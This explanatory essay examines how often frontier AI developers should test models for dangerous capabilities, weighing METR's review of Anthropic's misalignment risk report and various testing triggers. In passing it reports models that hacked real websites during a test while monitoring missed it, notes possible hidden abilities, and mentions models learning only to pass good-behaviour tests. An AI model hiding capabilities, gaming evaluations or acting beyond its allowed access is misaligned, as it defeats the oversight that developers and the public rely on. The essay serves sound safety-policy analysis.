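For some dangers, limited capability is the main protection. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. A misaligned model works towards ends that its developer did not intend and would not accept. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

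The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but it redacted nothing.

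If METR is right, the favourable rating won't last as the models improve. A developer that relies on good safeguards can hope to keep the risk low while capability rises, but one that relies on its models' weakness can't. Measuring capability helps most in the second case, because a low score on a thorough test shows that a model could do only limited harm, whatever its aims. A high score removes that reassurance, but it doesn't show that the model would do any harm.

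The limit holds only if testers see everything the model can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores for good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

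### Putting numbers on harm

A quantitative risk model tries to connect test scores to expected harm. For deliberate misuse, its simplest form is

expected harm = attempts × chance that safeguards fail × chance of success × harm per success.

A capability test is mainly evidence about the third factor. It may also be relevant to the first, because cheaper attacks attract more people. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's network was $168, and many more people could afford that than could afford a team of specialists. Estimating the other factors requires evidence about attackers, defences and consequences.

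Anthropic's August report uses a similar breakdown for misalignment. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company distinguishes misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The risk from each kind is the probability that it occurs, times the harm expected if it does, times the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic states its main claims about these factors in words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

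Mowshowitz accepts the formula but calls it an accounting identity, true by definition and useful only to someone who can measure the parts. The objection is serious because errors multiply. If each of the three parts could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27. The formula is still useful for showing where the evidence is thin.

One weak point is the share of harm that monitoring would prevent. Mowshowitz cites an Anthropic test in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review past tests. That makes it harder to believe that staff would catch a misaligned model in time.

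Expert judgement can fill gaps in such a model, but it can be inaccurate, as the biology trial showed. Before the results were known, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27 percent with AI. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. A risk model built on these forecasts would have overstated the AI group's success rate about fivefold and predicted a large benefit from AI that the trial didn't find. This was a single trial, and forecasts about cyberattacks might well be too low.

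### A test for each danger

The contrast between biology and cybersecurity is the main argument for testing each danger separately. Mowshowitz describes a similar mismatch in AI research. An internal Anthropic model was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's general index, equal to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. He suspects that Anthropic had specialised the model for internal work. A company that scheduled its tests by the general index might have seen no reason to examine that model for its effect on AI research.

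Separate tests also let evaluators correct a trend in the field where it matters. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded the projections. Over six months, task length would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the first rate and 2.4 at the second. The revision supports separate tracking but also shows how unreliable a trend for a single field can be.

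The tests are themselves proxies, and sometimes poor ones. Written biology questions failed to predict what novices would achieve in a laboratory. In cybersecurity, *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) and its cyber security centre (NCSC), warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. It therefore also reports on weekly sessions in which specialists used leading models to search the government's public code for flaws.

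According to the blog post on its August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have also become too easy, and the company is now less confident in its rating of that risk as low. A set of separate tests covers only the dangers that someone thought to include. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its main categories, although he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own.

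These objections apply even more strongly to a general index, which is further removed from any particular harm. Evaluators can at least check a biology test against a laboratory trial, or a cyber test against real software, to learn how misleading its results are. But these checks take time. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their trial ended, which is as long as Anthropic's entire testing interval under its 2025 policy.

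## How long can a developer wait between tests, and what could replace the clock?

A developer can calculate how long to wait between tests from three numbers: how far its model is from being dangerous, how fast models improve, and how large a sudden jump in capability it wants to allow for. Nobody knows any of these numbers well, but the calculation shows how much a fixed interval depends on each one and gives a standard for comparing fixed intervals with other triggers for testing.

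### A formula for the interval

Suppose a test puts a model B points below the index score at which it would become dangerous. B is the safety buffer. The score then rises steadily by r points a year, and at some moment before the next test it may also jump by J points. After T years, the model may have gained rT + J points. It stays below the danger level as long as

rT + J ≤ B,

so the longest safe interval is

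T = (B − J) / r.

If progress is steady, a 10-point buffer lasts 8.6 months at 14 points a year, Epoch AI's trend for the best models. It lasts 4.2 months at 28.8 points a year, the pace Anthropic fitted to its own index. If the developer assumes the slower pace but reserves 8 points for a jump like the one to Claude Mythos Preview, the remaining 2 points last 1.7 months.

Testing also takes time. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and decide what to do within about a month of a test coming due. Progress continues during that time, so the last column of the table subtracts a month.

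| Points gained a year | Points held back for a jump | Longest safe interval | Interval if testing takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 8.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 28.8 | 0 | 4.2 months | 3.2 months |
| 14 | 8 | 1.7 months | 0.7 months |
| 28.8 | 8 | 0.8 months | None |

A six-month schedule is short enough only in the first row. A three-month schedule is short enough in the first two rows, with about five days to spare in the second. Neither is short enough if the developer allows for a large jump.

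A trigger based on effective compute requires a test after a fixed gain, however long that gain takes. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a K-fold rise takes ln K / ln g years. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months. If the pace doubles, so that ninefold growth takes six months, the same trigger requires a test every 3.8 months without any change to the policy.

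Anthropic's original buffer left a factor of 1.5 for testing. By the same formula, that factor equals 2.2 months at ninefold growth and 1.1 months at double the pace, so a month of testing would just have fitted at the faster pace.

### How far can anyone trust the inputs?

The 10-point buffer is invented and may have no real counterpart, because a general index doesn't measure any particular danger. A developer can build a buffer into a more specific test by lowering the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task by succeeding 10 percent of the time and reached the warning level by passing half the tasks.

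If the concern is a model that succeeds half the time, a 10 percent pass mark leaves a buffer of ln 9, or about 2.2 units of log-odds. A model that gains four units a year, as in the invented example of the S-shaped curve, would use up that buffer in about six and a half months. This buffer at least concerns a relevant task, but someone still has to decide which success rate is dangerous.

The rate r is also uncertain. METR thought Anthropic might be improving its models 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. If the earlier pace was about 15 points a year, a 10-point buffer would last between 2.7 and 6.2 months. The starting score can also be wrong. If the test understates the model's score by 3 points, the buffer is really 7 points, which at 14 points a year lasts 6 months instead of 8.6.

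The jump J is the hardest of the three to estimate. Reserving 8 points for another jump like Mythos Preview's counts some progress twice, because two months at Anthropic's old pace would have added about 2.6 points anyway. Reserving only the other 5.4 points lengthens the safe interval from 1.7 to 3.9 months.

But an earlier jump was larger, and the largest may still be to come. OpenAI's o1 scored about 14 points more than the version of GPT-4o released seven months before it. Scores were then rising by about 8 points a year, so ordinary progress accounts for less than 5 of those points. To allow for a jump the size of the remainder, a developer would have to test about every two and a half weeks. If J is as large as B, no schedule is frequent enough, and the developer has to test each new model before anyone uses it.

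### What would make a test due?

The table compares the clock with six other triggers in three situations.

| Trigger | Outsiders build better agent software for a released model | The developer trains a much stronger model | Nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months have passed | Test within six months | Test within six months | Unneeded test |
| A new release | No test | Test before release | No test |
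| A fourfold rise in effective compute | No test | Test if the rise is large enough | No test |
| A five-point rise on an index | Test if someone reruns the index with the new software | Test if the score rises enough | No test |
| Expert judgement | Test if staff notice | Test if staff call the gain significant | No test |
| A new technique | Test once staff learn of the software | Test only if the method also applies to older models | No test |
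| An interval that shortens with faster progress | Test on schedule | Test on schedule, or sooner if the pace has risen | Unneeded test |

Only the two time-based triggers guarantee a test in the first situation. Three others could lead to one, but only if somebody reruns the index, notices the gain or learns of the new software.

### Testing every release or checkpoint

A test before every release deals with jumps directly, because the developer measures the new model's abilities instead of guessing J in advance. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and another before the developer releases a deliberate change that undermines the earlier case for the model's safety. Outsiders can easily check part of this, because releases are public and anyone can see whether test results come with them.

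This trigger misses improvements made after release and any danger from staff using the model before it. Testing checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, covers much of the danger before release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for complying with EU and Californian rules, calls for light tests at each doubling of effective compute and after each phase of post-training. It also calls for light tests before the developer gives the model to new teams, connects it to new tools, or uses it to run significant internal operations. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, the doublings alone would trigger a test every 3.8 months.

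METR allows these light tests to be automated, so they take little work. But a checkpoint can look weaker than the finished model will be. In METR's earlier experiment, GPT-4 succeeded at 5 percent of agent tasks before post-training and 30 percent afterwards. Anthropic therefore required at least basic fine-tuning for its full tests, to make the model better at following instructions and using tools and less likely to refuse. Doing this at every checkpoint would reveal more of the model's abilities but take much more work.

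Full testing before every release is also demanding. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, so month-long tests of the two models would have overlapped. *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*, an essay on the EU code, warns that drawing out a model's abilities now takes significant computing and time. Releases can also pressure testers to finish quickly, as the critic of Anthropic's 2024 policy warned.

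A company can avoid the trigger by delaying the official release while more and more people use the model, or by calling a substantial change a minor update. Exceptions make such cases harder to judge. Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance staff consider the remaining risk acceptable. This is reasonable for a small trial, but outsiders can't easily see how many testers there are or what they can do with the model.

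### A rise on a benchmark index

A developer could instead run a full test whenever its best model gains five points on an index. At 14 points a year this would happen about every 4.3 months, and at 28.8 points about every 2.1 months. This rule adjusts to the pace of progress, as the compute trigger does, but it also reflects gains the compute trigger misses, such as those from reasoning training or better tools, provided the developer includes them when it runs the benchmarks.

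The measurement takes little extra work because developers run many of these benchmarks anyway, but it is too noisy for a small threshold. If each score could be wrong by 1.6 points either way, like that of Claude Opus 4.6, the difference between two independent scores could be wrong by about 2.3 points. A five-point trigger might then set off a test after a real gain of 2.7 points, or not until the gain reached 7.3. Refitting the scale can also change old scores, so the policy would have to specify which version of the index counts.

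An index trigger works worst for specialised models. The internal Anthropic model that did much better on a test of research ability was only 1.5 points ahead on the general index, so a five-point rule would not have been triggered. Separate triggers for cybersecurity, biology and AI research would help, though each would be noisier because it would be based on fewer tests.

Companies want their products to score well on public benchmarks, and they would lose sales by hiding a gain. But they could still report a low score for an internal model, or choose benchmarks on which their models have stopped improving. Outside researchers can rerun the index on released models, but they depend on the developer's figures for internal ones.

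### Expert judgement

Staff can notice changes that no index measures. An engineer may see that a model now finishes a kind of attack it used to abandon, or that a new tool makes an old weakness irrelevant. Relying on such judgement takes almost no work until someone decides that a model is significantly more capable, and a test can then follow the same day.

It fails when staff don't notice a gain or have a reason to play it down. GovAI notes that under Anthropic's older policy, crossing a threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Under the current policy, finding that a new model is significantly more capable mainly obliges Anthropic to publish an analysis. The incentive to avoid that finding is now weaker, but it remains because the analysis takes work and may delay a release.

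Even honest experts may disagree about what "significantly" means. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a better standard from the UK government, under which several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. A rule with no number can hardly meet that standard. A company could come closer by listing examples of significant gains in advance, such as a ten-point gain on a named cyber test, and recording its reasons each time it decides that no test is due.

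Companies' safety policies are often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. They found that phrases like "as appropriate" leave companies free to adapt but make it hard for outsiders to tell whether they have kept a promise. The scores cover only written policies, so actual practice may be better or worse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that company's policy, similarly criticises the policy's reliance on internal judgement.

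An outside review helps only if the reviewers can question the judgement itself. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review could confirm that staff had considered whether a model was significantly more capable without establishing that they were right.

### New techniques on old models

The trigger closest to the clock's original purpose is the appearance of a better technique. For example, when someone publishes stronger agent software, the developer tests its existing models with it. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous abilities with the best available enhancements and treating the result as a lower bound, since later techniques may improve performance further.

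Under the EU code's version of this rule, a developer must update its report on a model if better testing methods, new tools or more computing per answer materially undermine the earlier case for its safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what thorough elicitation under the code can involve: changing the computing allowed per answer, the software around the model, its tools, its fine-tuning and its prompts. Four options for each of these five would give 1,024 combinations for a single model. Developers can test only a few, so they may miss the best one.

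Testing also takes more work with each model still in service. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* reduces this work by letting developers reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. A developer could reduce it further by trying new techniques on one model first and testing the others only if the techniques help. Starting with a weaker model would miss techniques that work only on stronger ones, so the best model available is the safest choice.

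Outsiders can repeat the work on models whose weights are public. For other models they usually get limited access and little time, so a company could retest with weak techniques and report no change. It could also learn of a technique late. Attackers don't publish their best methods, and a method the company has never heard of can't trigger a retest.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that monitoring could reduce the need for both exhaustive testing and a large buffer. A developer that sees what customers send to its model may spot a dangerous enhancement and restrict access. But it can't see what someone does with a stolen copy. Anthropic therefore wanted its 2025 tests to leave room for capabilities that thieves might add in the months after testing, or that customers might add through the company's fine-tuning service.

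### Shortening the interval when progress speeds up

A developer could still test at fixed intervals but set their length using the measured rate of capability gains. If six months is acceptable when capabilities rise 14 points a year, the equivalent interval at 28.8 points a year is 6 × 14/28.8, or about 2.9 months.

Suppose the pace rises to 28.8 points a year just after a test. On a fixed six-month schedule, the model gains 14.4 points before the next test and another 2.4 during a month of testing, for a total of 16.8. If the developer instead notices the change after three months and shortens the interval, a test is due at once. The total gain by the end of testing is 9.6 points, barely within a 10-point buffer.

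This depends on noticing the change that soon. The method of Ho, Denain and colleagues detected changes that quickly in simulations with moderate noise, though it often raised false alarms. A false alarm here only leads to an early test, which is acceptable if testing capacity is available. Late detection is more worrying. A single company has fewer models to measure than the whole industry, and METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared about a year after the faster period began. With a delay that long, the company would have completed two intervals at the old length before shortening the third.

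A shorter interval also means more frequent tests, with less time for each. If a full test takes a month and is repeated every 2.9 months, testing takes up about a third of the calendar. Automated tests may become quicker as AI improves, but an eight-week laboratory trial with novices will not.

The company controls the baseline rate, the period over which it measures the current rate, and the index itself. If it publishes these inputs, outsiders can recalculate the date of the next test. If it keeps them private, a formula offers little more assurance than judgement does. One safeguard would be to shorten the interval on weak evidence of faster progress but lengthen it only after results from several models confirm a slowdown.

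Forecasts could warn the developer before the rate rises. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier, or level of danger, that any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or probabilities and must state their assumptions. If the earliest plausible date is five months away, a six-month interval between tests is too long. The EU's AI Office can see the unredacted estimate, so it could at least compare it with the developer's testing schedule.

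### The case for the clock

Outsiders can check whether a company tested a model by a certain date without knowing its training compute or internal scores, and without first agreeing on a definition of capability. A regulator can set the same deadline for every company, including those that share no benchmarks.

Plain wording is still necessary. In *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, a forum discussion of the 2024 changes, an Anthropic employee told a critic that the policy already promised a full assessment every six months. But clarifying when six months begin and end is much easier than defining "significantly more capable".

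The clock also covers improvements that nobody thought to measure. When the date arrives, testers have to look at the model again, even if its compute, weights and benchmark scores haven't changed. They may find that new software has made it much better at a dangerous task. Stelling and colleagues favour a fixed period because it accounts for post-training gains and means testing doesn't depend on a company noticing a jump in capability.

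A known date also helps with planning. Specialists in biology or cybersecurity can reserve the time, and the developer can prepare a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. When a test is triggered by an unexpected capability gain, the developer has to use whichever specialists are available that week.

### The case against it

If a company tests its models every six months, they can gain 7 points between tests at a rate of 14 points a year, or 14.4 points at a rate of 28.8. The company meets its six-month commitment in both cases, although the second gain is larger than the whole buffer in the example. It can also start using a much stronger model the day after a test and, unless another rule applies, wait almost six months to test it.

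Testing on a fixed schedule wastes effort when little has changed. The EU code allows developers to skip the six-month update if a model's abilities, tendencies and circumstances of use haven't changed since the last report. That saves work when the model hasn't changed, but developers need the test partly to find out whether its abilities have. A light test with the newest tools would be better grounds for skipping a full test than a statement that the weights are the same.

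The most serious objection is that a deadline pressures developers to finish a shallow test on time, which looks like compliance, rather than a thorough one three days late, which is a visible breach. Anthropic's experience with its three-month schedule suggests that this pressure is real. A deadline therefore needs a minimum standard for the test, including how much effort goes into elicitation, and outsiders can't check that standard from the date.

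### Using a date as a backstop

Many of these weaknesses matter less if the clock only limits how long a developer can go without a test when the other triggers haven't produced one. METR combines them this way in its example policy. The policy calls for light tests after changes in training, access or tools, and a full assessment after any material change in what a model can do. Without such a change, the company's most capable models on the market still get a full assessment at least every six months. METR says the template isn't its own recommendation, and the template leaves a blank for each company to justify its choice of triggers.

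The formula shows why a backstop can be longer than a stand-alone interval. If the developer tests every new model before anyone uses it, r and J have to cover only later improvements to those models. Suppose those improvements add 7 points a year, half the rate at the frontier, and the developer holds back 3 points for an unusually good new tool. A 10-point buffer would then last (10 − 3)/7, or one year. If the improvements added 14 points a year instead, the buffer would last six months.

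Both rates are guesses, but a developer could measure the actual rate by keeping one older model unchanged, retesting it every quarter with the best tools then available, and recording how much its score rises. The result would apply most directly to that model and those tests, and the developer would need at least a year of results to tell whether the rate was steady.

The exceptions to the backstop also need care. METR's template follows the EU code in waiving the six-month assessment if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. This avoids an expensive test of a model that will soon be superseded, but the older model stays in use and may go almost seven months without a full assessment. After the release, the older model may no longer count among the company's most capable, in which case the six-month rule stops applying to it. It would then get a new full assessment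 only if the company recognised that something about it had materially changed.
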